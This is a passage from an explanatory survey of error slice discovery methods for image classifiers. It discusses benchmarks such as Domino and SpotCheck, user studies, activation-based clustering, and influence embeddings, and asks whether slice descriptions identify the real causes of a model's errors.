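Some researchers think that an explanation should ignore internal differences between models that don't affect their outputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, study attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. They require two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same attributions, and call this implementation invariance. Training can reach the same function with different internal values, depending on where it started, and they see no reason for the attributions to differ because of this.

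This requirement doesn't justify the slice descriptions, because A and B agree on only 200 images. They are different functions, so their attributions may differ. But the requirement does limit the objection that a description is disconnected from the model's inference. To learn whether a classifier relies on background or size, a researcher needs its outputs on the right inputs, but may not need to look inside it.

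The internals matter more to someone who wants to alter the network. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a lookup table with a shared rule that makes identical predictions. For addition modulo p, the table has p² entries. If each entry gives probabilities for p possible answers, p − 1 of them can vary freely, so the table's predictions can change in p²(p − 1) independent ways. The shared rule's predictions can change in only p − 1. For p = 5, that is 100 ways for the table and 4 for the rule. An engineer could correct one answer in the table without affecting the others, but a change to the shared rule would affect many answers at once.

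### Other ways to arrive at the wrong cause

A description can also be wrong even when the predictions contain enough information to identify the cause, because the method may lack the words for it. If Domino's list contained phrases for backgrounds but none for sizes, it could not give the right description of model B's errors, however varied the test photographs were. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes the same limit in medicine. An algorithm that has a patient's age and blood pressure may name age as the cause of a disease when the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded.

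The auxiliary model also has biases. Konforti and colleagues show a group of women in CelebA whom a classifier mistook for men. Bias-to-Text attributed the errors to "native" and Domino to "man". Domino may have produced "man" only because CLIP was confused by the same faces as the classifier, in which case the description repeats the mistake instead of explaining it. Konforti and colleagues chose this example and ran Domino on groups that their own method had found, so it is evidence that such descriptions occur, but not of how often.

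A description can also name the wrong cause when two attributes usually, but not always, occur together. If we add five large waterbirds on land to the invented test set, and model B classifies all five correctly, the test set can now distinguish size from background. But B still gets 20 of the 25 waterbirds on land wrong, an error rate of 80%, compared with 19% for all waterbirds. Any method that searches for high error rates could report "on land" as a severe weakness of model B, although B ignores the background. Comparing small and large waterbirds on land would reveal the mistake, but the comparison would depend on only five photographs of large birds.

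Other errors come from a combination of attributes. Konforti and colleagues built a dataset in which a network adds two handwritten digits, and coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red. Pairs of ones that weren't red became an error slice. A one on the left is common elsewhere in the data, and so are digits that aren't red, so neither attribute alone distinguishes the failures from other examples.

A combination of background and predicted size may also explain some of the errors on landbirds in front of water. In one group of these errors, Konforti and colleagues' network had wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized. In this dataset, medium-sized birds beside a lake are almost always waterbirds. The description "on water" would fit every image in the group but omit the wrong size prediction, which distinguished these images from the many landbirds on water that the network classified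 correctly.

A description may be too broad or too narrow in other ways. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a model may do badly on a group only because of a smaller, unlabelled group within it. They also found that methods often merge two separate weaknesses into one group, so a single phrase has to cover two causes. A description is too narrow when, for example, a method returns "zebras with people" for a model that fails on all zebras, and the user wrongly attributes the failures to the presence of people.

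When a method selects images because the model got them wrong, it can make a feature look like the cause of errors it has no effect on. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model with 90% accuracy on zebras with people. Out of 1,000 such images, it misclassifies 100. If a method returns only those 100, every image in the group shows a zebra with people and is misclassified, so the model appears to have 0% accuracy on zebras with people. But if its accuracy on zebras without people is also 90%, the presence of people makes no difference to the error rate.

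Measuring accuracy on all the images that fit the description would reveal the mistake. This check is needed even with access to the model's internals. Konforti and colleagues describe errors through the network's own concepts, but they too form their groups only from misclassified images.

### What Rudin and Bordt and colleagues argue

Konforti and colleagues support their complaint about disconnected explanations by citing two papers. Both are about explanations of black-box models in general, not error slices.

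*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mainly criticises building a second model to imitate a black box and treating the imitation as an explanation. Rudin argues that the imitation can't be perfect, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user may not know when. This objection is weaker against a slice description, which isn't meant to reproduce all of a model's predictions.

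Rudin also objects that an imitation can match a model's predictions almost perfectly and still use different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation that used race could be fairly accurate. It would produce explanations such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the original never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, when it fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. "Race" has the same role here as "on land" has for model B.

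Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. These terms would suit most slice descriptions. "Errors are concentrated among waterbirds on land" is a useful summary that a user can check, and it doesn't imply anything about what the classifier relied on. Rudin also acknowledges that imperfect explanations can help people notice a problem. A chest X-ray network had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine, and Rudin writes that even an "explainable" model would have revealed this.

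The paper by Bordt and colleagues is a less natural source for the complaint, because it deals with explanations of single decisions when the two sides have opposing interests, as when a bank explains to an applicant why it refused a loan. The bank can choose among many explanation methods and settings, and has reason to choose a result that the applicant can't contest. Bordt and colleagues consider such explanations useful in cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, and they include debugging among these. An engineer who runs a slice discovery method on their own classifier is debugging it, while a vendor who gives a regulator a list of its product's known weaknesses would be closer to the bank.

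Slice methods can give the same explanation for two models that work differently. The technical evidence from Bordt and colleagues is still relevant, though it concerns a different problem, in which one model gets several explanations. On a dataset of incomes, four methods, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, disagreed about which features had mattered for the same person and the same prediction. On a credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 ways to complete the sentence "you would have received a different decision if …" for each individual. LIME and SHAP test how a model responds to altered inputs, which Domino doesn't do, and they still disagreed, so testing the model directly doesn't guarantee a single explanation.

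Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision. That is a problem for anyone who cites them to support a method that claims to find the true source of errors. Some explanations are still false, though. Model B doesn't use the background at all, so "because it was on land" is false under any definition of a reason. When several features contribute, there may be no single feature that was *the* cause, but a method can still be wrong about whether changing a given feature would change the prediction.

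They recommend that an examiner who can query the model ignore the supplied explanations and test the decisions directly. This would also settle the case of A and B, since the examiner could test large birds on land instead of arguing over the phrase.

### When a description of behaviour is enough

Some decisions don't depend on the cause. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a barometer, which helps predict the weather without measuring the mechanism that produces it. But the paper adds that without a plausible mechanism, predictions are usually appropriate only as far as someone can validate them against outcomes. A mechanism gives people a basis for judging whether predictions about a new intervention are acceptable.

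Suppose a nature reserve wants to use model B, and a slice method has warned that the model fails on waterbirds on land. If the reserve's birds resemble the test set, the warning is accurate, and staff can check those photographs by hand. But if small waterbirds also swim on the reserve's lake, the model will misclassify them too, and the warning doesn't cover them. Checking only the waterbirds on land is safe only while size and background stay correlated. Staff can verify that by looking at the birds, without knowing anything about the model.

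Data collection can also succeed without a correct diagnosis if the new images resemble the failures and don't just match the phrase "on land". Photographs of small waterbirds on land would contradict both the rule that waterbirds appear on water and the rule that they are large, so retraining on them could help either model. If the team instead collected images of large waterbirds on land, model B would get only images it already classifies correctly.

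Another reply to the complaint is that some errors originate in the training data, so inspecting the model's inference wouldn't reveal their source. Plumb and colleagues trained networks to detect a square, but deliberately mislabelled the training images in certain groups. A simple example of such a group would be all images with both a square and a circle. Someone who understood every step of the resulting network might learn that a circle changes its answer from "square" to "no square". They would have to check the labels to learn that these were wrong, because the network was reproducing what it had been taught.

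Rarity raises the same difficulty. To create rare slices, Eyuboglu and colleagues limited a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class. A network's activations might show that it represents such images poorly, but a researcher would still need to count them in the training set to learn that they were rare.

Konforti and colleagues rely on such counts themselves. In one group of errors on blond men in CelebA, their network recognised the relevant attributes correctly but still gave the wrong label. They attribute these errors to the makeup of the dataset, where about 1.5% of the men have the combination of blond hair and "no big nose", compared with about 22% of the women. They used the network's concepts to choose which combination to count.

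## What do benchmarks and user studies show about slice descriptions?

Scoring a slice discovery method requires knowing which slices it should have found, but few public datasets label the groups on which a model fails. Until 2022, most researchers judged their methods by looking at the output, or tested them on purely synthetic data or a few known slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues then published a larger benchmark along with their method, Domino, and researchers still use its data and its main measure.

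Most evaluations since then have tested whether a method finds the right images, and fewer have tested its descriptions of them. Those that did counted a description as correct if it matched the name of a planted group, or if the model did badly on the images that fit the description.

### Domino's benchmark

Each test case, or "setting", consists of a dataset, a classifier, and labels for at least one slice on which the classifier does badly. To create settings, Eyuboglu and colleagues started from datasets with detailed labels, such as CelebA, which records 40 attributes of each face. They chose one attribute for the classifier to predict and another to define the slice. They then altered the data in one of three ways:

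- For a *rare* slice, they made a subclass scarce, so the classifier saw few examples of it.
- For a *correlation* slice, they selected images so that the two attributes had a correlation of between 0.2 and 0.8. The slice contains the images that go against the correlation, such as collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one.
- For a *noisy-label* slice, they gave between 1% and 30% of the images in a subclass the wrong label.

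They trained a new classifier on each altered dataset and kept the setting only if the classifier did worse on the slice. This produced 1,235 settings, of which 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity.

The main measure is precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belong to the true slice. Each true slice is compared with the discovered slice that fits it best. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

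That was the best result in 2022. In January 2025, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* reported higher precision than Domino on all three types of slice, using the 886 publicly available settings.

Precision-at-10 is a lenient measure. It counts only the group that best matches the slice, so returning twenty useless groups alongside a good one doesn't lower a method's score. A method can also get a perfect score with ten correct images, even if it misses most of the slice.

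A method may need little information about the images to find some slices. A simple baseline sorts images only by true label and predicted label, so all the missed collapsed lungs form one group and all the false alarms another. This baseline did better than Domino on correlation slices, which make up 706 of the 1,235 settings. On the rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's clustering had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method.

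In the X-ray example, if a classifier relies heavily on drains, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will have no drain, so the group of all misses already resembles the planted slice. The baseline can therefore score well without any information about drains. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that when a correlation is strong, a table of true and predicted labels may be enough to find the slice. Someone would still have to notice what the missed patients have in common.

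### Errors without a model

A trained classifier may also fail on groups that nobody planted, and a method that returns one of these groups gets no credit, although the weakness is real. To avoid this problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues created another 1,603 settings with simulated predictions.

In these settings, a program draws each prediction at random, with odds that depend only on the image's true label and whether the image is in the slice. For photographs, the predictions are correct 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it. The errors outside the slice are random, so they are unlikely to form another coherent group.

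No network processes the images in these settings, so there is no inference process for a description to be faithful to. If the planted slice is blond men, the program uses the images' annotations to assign more errors to blond men, and the hair, faces and backgrounds in the images have no effect.

On models with simulated errors, Domino's clustering with image-text embeddings reached a mean precision-at-10 of 0.570 on photographs, 0.765 on X-rays and 0.697 on brain recordings. These scores were often higher than those for trained classifiers, as expected, because simulated errors are easier to control.

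This is a fair test of whether a method can recover a group from a pattern of errors, but a method can score well on it even when the predictions contain no information about how a model processes images. A high score is therefore evidence that the method recovered the group, but not that it found the cause of the errors.

### The right name for three different causes

Eyuboglu and colleagues also scored Domino's phrases, though only for photographs. They counted a phrase as correct if it contained the name of the planted slice or a synonym from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning.

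| Type of slice | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy label | 39.0% | 48.7% |

The correct name ranks first in about four settings out of ten, whereas random guessing among thousands of phrases would almost never put it first. A user who reads only the top phrase will still get the wrong name in the other six.

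A correct slice name also gets full credit regardless of what caused the errors, even though rare images and wrong labels need different fixes. Eyuboglu and colleagues knew which problem they had introduced in each setting, so they could have scored whether a method identified it, although Domino has no step for doing so.

In the Domino paper's appendix, three classifiers for detecting seizures did badly on young patients, each in a different setting: rare, correlation and noisy label. In all three, Domino returned passages from medical reports that mentioned the patient's young age. These descriptions were accurate, and a hospital could use them to decide whose results to double-check. But a developer would not learn from them whether to add more young patients, break a correlation or correct the labels.

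### SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues designed SpotCheck to provide a complete list of a classifier's weaknesses, which they call blindspots. SpotCheck generates simple pictures of coloured shapes, and the classifier predicts whether each one contains a square. Real photographs would not allow a complete list, because nobody can check every group that a person might recognise in them.

The researchers created each blindspot by mislabeling every training image in a chosen group. They tested 100 configurations, each with its own dataset and classifier. The datasets varied in six to eight features, such as the presence of a circle or the texture of a shape. Each classifier had one to three blindspots, each defined by a combination of five to seven features. The classifiers were about 99% accurate outside their blindspots and almost always wrong inside them, so they were unlikely to have other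 coherent weaknesses.

SpotCheck is stricter than precision-at-10. A returned group belongs to a blindspot if at least 80% of the group's images come from that blindspot. A method discovers a blindspot if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the blindspot's images. The *discovery rate* is the share of blindspots that a method discovers, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of its returned groups that belong to no blindspot. A method can therefore discover the blindspot "zebras" by returning "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" as separate groups, but any group that belongs to no blindspot raises its false discovery rate.

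The researchers also planted blindspots in classifiers of real photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder. They could not calculate a false discovery rate because these classifiers probably had other, unknown weaknesses.

| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Discovery rate, photographs |
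|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, clusters images in a two-dimensional map of the classifier's activations. It came first on both kinds of image but still missed about half the planted blindspots in photographs. On the public part of Domino's benchmark, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* usually ranked PlaneSpot last of four methods, behind Domino and Spotlight. So the best method depends on how researchers plant the slices and score the results.

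All four methods did worse when a classifier had more blindspots. Plumb and colleagues point out that Domino's benchmark plants only one blindspot in each classifier, so its results may be too optimistic. Most of the methods did worse on blindspots that combined more features, and all of them were less likely to find a blindspot that depended on whether the square was above the middle of the picture.

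SpotCheck's ground truth comes closer than Domino's to the cause of the classifier's errors. Changing one of the features that define a blindspot moves a picture out of the blindspot, where the classifier is almost always correct. If the blindspot requires a circle, removing the circle should usually correct the answer. An accurate list of the features would therefore identify what in a picture triggers the error.

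SpotCheck scores only the groups of images, so a method can get a perfect score without naming any feature. Every blindspot also came from mislabelled training images, and none of the four methods examines the training labels. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that blindspots created this way may differ from ones that arise naturally. When they planted blindspots in classifiers trained on photographs, only 65 of 90 classifiers learned all the intended ones.

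### What people conclude from a slice

Johnson and colleagues studied how people try to describe a slice by looking at it. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs, without planting any errors, and looked at how often it missed airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of errors as a baseline. This gave 60 slices, 40 of them from the two algorithms.

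The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they looked at the top 20 images, with the errors marked, and wrote a hypothesis describing a group on which the model underperforms. They also selected the images that fit their hypothesis and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people saw each slice, and the study collected 180 hypotheses in total.

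The participants saw the images in Domino's slices but not the phrases Domino generates. The study therefore tests whether the slices help people reach correct conclusions, and provides no direct evidence about descriptions from an auxiliary model.

To check each hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the images of that object by how well they matched the description. They went through the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that fit. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on these images than on a comparison sample of the same object. They could not find at least 15 suitable images for 44 hypotheses, so the correctness results cover the other 136.

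| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Images that fit the hypothesis (average of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Domino's slices helped people considerably, and the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The differences involving PlaneSpot were not significant. Participants found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors. Still, more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on Domino's slices were wrong, as were about half of those based on PlaneSpot's.

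The 35% for random errors is higher than one might expect, since these images were not grouped by any shared feature. Participants may have spotted real patterns in them, or they may have relied on general knowledge, such as that networks tend to miss small or half-hidden objects. The study had no condition in which people guessed without seeing any errors, so it is hard to tell how much the images helped.

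#### Coherent slices were no more reliable

Johnson and colleagues found no evidence that a slice is more likely to reveal a real weakness when one description fits most of its images, although many researchers had treated this coherence as a sign of quality. The number of images that fit a hypothesis had almost no correlation with the size of the performance gap (0.08, p = 0.47) or with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06, p = 0.60). When at least 15 of the 20 images fit, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms' slices.

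The researchers suspect that this happens because the algorithms look for images with high error rates. As in the earlier example of zebras with people, a slice can look coherent only because the algorithm left out similar images that the model got right. Users are likely to be convinced by a description that fits every image they see, so this result is a reason not to judge descriptions by how well they fit those images.

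People also interpret the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as a PlaneSpot slice they described as broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three disagreed. In most cases, then, the description a developer acts on would depend partly on who looked at the images. The researchers suggest that disagreement could be useful if a team tests the different descriptions as competing hypotheses.

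*What Is Wrong with My Model?* similarly recommends that developers use slice discovery to generate a hypothesis and then test it on all the examples that fit the description. Its tool collects these examples.

#### How firm the percentages are

The exact figures depend on how the researchers chose images for the check. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical pictures highest, and these are often easier for the model too. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli images. Suppose a hypothesis predicts that the model does worse on a certain kind of broccoli image, and its accuracy on those images is 60%. The hypothesis counts as correct if the baseline is 88%, because accuracy is 28 points lower, but wrong if the baseline is 58%, because accuracy is 2 points higher.

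Johnson and colleagues used CLIP's top 100 images for the comparison because CLIP had also selected the images for each hypothesis, so both samples should have a similar bias. When they used the whole class instead, fewer hypotheses counted as correct. In a small trial with five hypotheses, a different way of searching with CLIP lowered the model's average accuracy on matching images from 47% to 30%. The main findings held under all the variations they tried, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the 73% figure.

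In this study, a hypothesis is correct if it identifies *where* the model underperforms. If the network misses most broccoli on pizza, "broccoli on pizza" is correct whether the cheese hides the broccoli, the pieces are small, or the network relies on nearby vegetables to recognize broccoli. Participants did not have to choose between these causes, and the check could not have distinguished them.

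### Scoring the sentences

Csurka and colleagues developed measures that score sentences without participants. Their method selects sentences from a fixed list. For each sentence *s*, they calculate ω(*s*), the model's average performance on the images that fit the sentence. The sentence describes a failure if

ω(*s*) < ω(average) − β.

They usually set the margin β to a fifth of the standard deviation of the model's performance. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the margin would be 8 percentage points, which is a much easier test than the 20 points in the user study.

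The *average hardness ratio* is the share of returned sentences that pass this test, averaged over the clusters of difficult images. The *average coverage ratio* measures how many images in a cluster fit the sentences returned for it. Two other measures use the full set of returned sentences. One is the share of all passing sentences on the list that the method returned, and the other also penalises the method for returning sentences that fail.

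It was important to measure hardness and coverage separately, because the sentences that described the images best often did not describe a weakness of the model. A simple baseline returned the three sentences closest to each difficult cluster, without comparing the cluster with an easier one. It had the best coverage, but its hardness ratio was sometimes very low, especially on street scenes from India.

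For example, Csurka and colleagues took a segmentation network trained on clear daytime streets in European cities and tested it on ACDC, a set of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The baseline and all three methods that compare difficult clusters with easy ones returned the sentence about foggy weather. The images did show fog, and most people would expect fog to cause trouble, but the network's performance in fog was not far enough below average for the sentence to pass the test. Csurka and colleagues regard this as a less serious mistake because it came close.

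The model was weak on night scenes, and the baseline correctly returned "taken at night". The other three methods, which use comparisons with easier clusters, missed this weakness because the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes.

The scores also depend on the list. One list, written by a language model, had 1,016 sentences, including several ways of saying that it was dark, such as "mesmerizing moonlight" and "enigmatic night". A method that returns three sentences per cluster can't include them all, so it appears to miss many failures even when it has found the important one. For some datasets, an image-text model judges which images fit a sentence, so part of the ground truth comes from an auxiliary model too.

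Csurka and colleagues' test measures only a difference in performance, though they describe the sentences that pass it as pointing to reasons for failure. In the invented bird example with five added photographs, model B got 80% of the waterbirds on land wrong, so "on land" would easily pass as a reason for its errors, even though the model did not use the background.

### Evaluations since 2025

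Newer benchmarks use more realistic images and better baselines, but they still mostly score the groups a method finds. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), previously called SliceLens, introduced a benchmark of errors in object detection and segmentation. Three computer vision researchers examined the mistakes of four detectors and a segmentation network on more than 12,000 images and defined 42 error slices. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which mistakes belonged to each slice. On the detection slices, the GH-ESD method had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method.

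These slices have an advantage over planted ones because they come from real mistakes. But the benchmark pools errors from several networks, and one detector may miss bicycles behind people for a different reason than another. Zhang and colleagues also replaced every prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer before running the evaluation. This removes unknown weaknesses that would complicate the scoring, but the predictions no longer match those of any real network. The remaining pattern of errors is partly artificial, as it is in Domino's simulated predictions.

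Konforti and colleagues object that descriptions are disconnected from a model's inference, but they also use precision-at-10, along with the share of each matched slice that belongs to the true group. Both measures compare only lists of images, so neither can detect the disconnection.

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, without using planted groups. It proposes measures of how potent and how varied the discovered failures are, and checks these measures against human judgment. It also groups the questions by the cognitive skills they require. Such a category describes the question but does not explain the failure, since a model could get a counting question wrong because it overlooked an object or because it lost count.

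Chen and colleagues write that they could not find a standard evaluation process and that "error slices have no ground truths". Suitable baselines are also hard to choose because different methods divide the work between people and algorithms in different ways.

They also ran a small experiment on whether separate slices have separate causes. They chose one slice that combined several tags, such as an object's colour and pose, and trained the model on 20 matching images from held-out data to fix it. The model also improved on other error slices that shared some of those tags, and they conclude that error slices are not distinct bugs. The improvement does not prove that the slices had a common cause, because additional training images can help a model in many ways. If the slices did have a common cause, a benchmark that counts each recovered slice as a separate success could be counting the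 same cause several times.

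## Does using the model's own activations or training data solve the problem?

The invented models A and B predict the same labels for the same 200 birds, so a method that uses only predictions has to describe their errors identically. A method that also uses their activations, or estimates which training images contributed to their errors, can describe them differently, because A and B may differ in both. But even with the information it needs, a method can still lead to a description that gives the wrong cause.

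### Grouping images by activations

GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot look for groups in the failing classifier's own activations. GEORGE compresses the activations with UMAP, which shortens vectors while keeping neighbours close together, and then clusters the images of each class separately. Spotlight moves a soft-edged window through the space of activations to maximize the average loss inside it. When Eyuboglu and colleagues compared Spotlight with Domino, they required the window to cover at least 2% of the images so that it couldn't shrink to a handful of bad errors.

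PlaneSpot works on one class at a time. It takes the activations just before the output layer and compresses them to two coordinates, s₁ and s₂, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. It then adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class, h, as a third coordinate:

r = (s₁, s₂, w · h)

A mixture model sorts these points into clusters, and PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

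When Plumb and colleagues tuned PlaneSpot on 20 of their synthetic test cases, it discovered 57% of the planted weaknesses without the third coordinate (w = 0) and 95% with it (w = 0.025). Clusters based on activations alone often failed to isolate the errors.

The clusters also depend on the compression. In another trial on 50 synthetic cases, PlaneSpot found about 85% of the weaknesses when it compressed the activations to two or four dimensions, but only 53% with sixteen. When it missed a weakness, it had often merged that weakness with another. Plumb and colleagues looked at the two-dimensional maps for ten cases where this happened often, and could easily see the separate weaknesses in eight of them. In those eight, the clustering algorithm had merged groups that the classifier's activations kept apart. A cluster of activations is therefore not necessarily a group that the classifier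 treats alike.

Two other methods use less of the failing model than they may seem to. Barlow takes its features from a network trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to alter a classifier's answer. It fits a decision tree that predicts failures from these features. Plumb and colleagues classify these features as an external model's representation, like Domino's. If the tree learns only from these features and a list of errors, it would be the same for models A and B.

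*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* uses CLIP embeddings and takes only the loss on each image from the failing model. Its contribution is a geometric measure of coherence. The method links each image to its k nearest neighbours, setting qᵢⱼ = 1 if image j is among the neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a slice S is the average number of these links per member that stay inside the slice:

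compactness(S) = (1 / |S|) · Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over pairs of images in S.

The search gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ · lossᵢ + λ Σᵢⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

while limiting the total weight to a fixed share of the dataset. The first term favours images with high losses, and the second favours images that are neighbours.

Compactness matches people's categories better than a simpler measure, the variance of the embeddings. In CelebA, compactness rose as the group became more specific, from 0.13 for women and 0.35 for blond people to 0.38 for blond women. Variance was higher for blond men than for blond people in general, although it should fall as a group becomes more specific.

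A compact slice still has to be described, and the description can fail to identify why the model makes errors. In one case study, the method found a slice of toxic online comments that a language model classified with 25.2% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for all toxic comments. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from the whole class and asked for the main difference. Its answer was that the slice contained detailed discussions that criticised conservatism and defended marginalised groups. After reading the comments, the researchers inferred that the classifier tends to treat very positive attitudes towards minorities as a sign that a comment is harmless. They may be right, but they did not test this by rewriting comments to change the attitude. The slice may also differ from other toxic comments in length, vocabulary or the absence of swearing.

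### Encoded but not used

Even a method that reads the right activations can suggest the wrong cause, because a network may encode an attribute without using it for the prediction. Consider a classifier with two classes whose output layer computes a single score from the activations h just before it:

score = v · h + b

Here v holds the output layer's weights and b is a constant. Suppose that moving an image from water to land changes its activations by an amount c in some direction u, and that v · u = 0. Then

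v · (h + c·u) + b = v · h + b,

so the score stays the same. But the activations have moved by a distance of |c| times the length of u, and a clustering algorithm that works with distances may put the two images in different groups.

If h has d values, it can vary in d − 1 independent directions without changing the score. A ResNet-18 has 512 values at this point, so 511 directions have no effect on a two-class decision. Clustering treats these directions like any others unless the method gives more weight to the one that affects the score. PlaneSpot gives that direction some extra weight by including confidence as a coordinate, but its other two coordinates can still reflect attributes that the classifier ignores.

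Model B, which classifies birds by size, could easily encode the background as well. Its early layers might respond to water because they respond to textures. If the background strongly affects B's activations, a clustering algorithm could group all 25 waterbirds on land from the larger test set, including the five large ones that B classifies correctly. The name "waterbirds on land" would then describe a group that came from B's own activations, but the background would still not cause the errors.

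Activations could in principle show that a classifier does not use the background. A classifier that uses the background must carry information about it in some form, at least up to the point where it affects the answer. If a researcher could show that a layer contains no such information, then nothing after that layer could be using the background, unless the information arrived by another route. In practice, a failed search shows only that one method did not find the information. Even if a search finds it, the classifier may not be using it, so a researcher still has to change the activations and check whether the answer changes.

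### Why CLIP beat the classifier's own activations

Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings by changing only the input to Domino's clustering step. For photographs, they tried CLIP, the classifier's own final-layer activations, the activations of a randomly initialised network, and BiT, a large network pretrained on images without text.

On trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT performed equally well, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points in precision-at-10. BiT was trained without text, so the advantage probably came from broad visual knowledge rather than language.

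The gap was much smaller on correlation slices, where an attribute such as a chest drain correlates with the label. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a classifier relying on such an attribute is likely to represent it in its activations. The pattern was similar for chest X-rays, where the classifier's activations did worst on rare and noisy-label slices but were competitive with specially trained image-text embeddings on correlation slices.

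The 15-point difference measures coherence, so it does not show that CLIP explains errors better. The planted slices come from annotations such as "blond" or "wearing glasses", and an embedding scores well if it separates images the way people do. CLIP and BiT unsurprisingly do this better, because they learned from far more varied images than a classifier that only had to recognise one attribute. But a more coherent group can reflect less faithfully how the classifier sorts images.

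Suppose a classifier has seen so few night-time photographs that it represents them much like badly exposed daytime ones. CLIP would separate the two groups, and "at night" would accurately describe one of them. The classifier's activations would mix the groups and get a low score, even though the mixing would be a clue to why the classifier fails. But a low score isn't evidence of faithfulness, because an embedding that mixes groups may just be a poor one.

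The randomly initialised network's results are another reason for caution. With simulated errors, it scored 23 points below CLIP but still reached a mean precision-at-10 of about 0.34. Some of that score must come from the labels and predictions, which Domino's clustering step also uses. But random layers also preserve some information about an image, and here they had no part in producing the errors.

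Plumb and colleagues found that using the classifier's own activations helped on synthetic images. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use them, were less affected than Barlow and Domino by which features defined a weakness. On photographs, however, Domino did better than Spotlight, and further tests showed that Domino's use of CLIP was part of the reason. The researchers suspect that CLIP suits photographs better because it was trained on similar images. An outside embedding may therefore work well on everyday scenes but miss a texture or position that matters to the classifier.

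### InfEmbed: "wrong for the same reason"

All these methods group images that are similar in some embedding. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) propose grouping errors by cause instead. They define a slice as coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason". Their example is a hip-fracture detector that is moved to a new hospital. It might fail on some X-rays because it had learned to rely on a trace left by the old hospital's scanner, and on others because they come from kinds of patients missing from its training data. A good method should return these two groups of errors as separate slices.

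To make "the same reason" measurable, they use influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example z would change if someone removed a training example z′ and retrained the model. The estimate is

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the loss on z fastest. The Hessian H describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change in each direction. A positive result means that removing z′ would raise the loss on z, so z′ was helping the prediction, while a negative result means that z′ was making it worse.

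The influence explanation of a test example, E(z), is the list of its influences from every training example. Two errors then have the same reason if their lists are similar. With a million training images, however, each list would have a million entries. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate H⁻¹ as M λ⁻¹ Mᵀ, where λ is a small diagonal matrix, and define the influence embedding

μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z).

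In most of their experiments, this vector has 100 entries. The dot product μ(z′) · μ(z) gives the approximate influence of z′ on z, so test examples with similar embeddings must also have similar lists:

‖E(z₁) − E(z₂)‖² ≤ C · ‖μ(z₁) − μ(z₂)‖²

C is a constant that depends on the training data. The resulting method, InfEmbed, runs K-means on the embeddings, which groups them into a chosen number of clusters so that the points in each are close to its centre. In a variant, the user sets a maximum accuracy and a minimum size, and the algorithm keeps splitting clusters until it finds slices that meet both limits or the clusters become too small.

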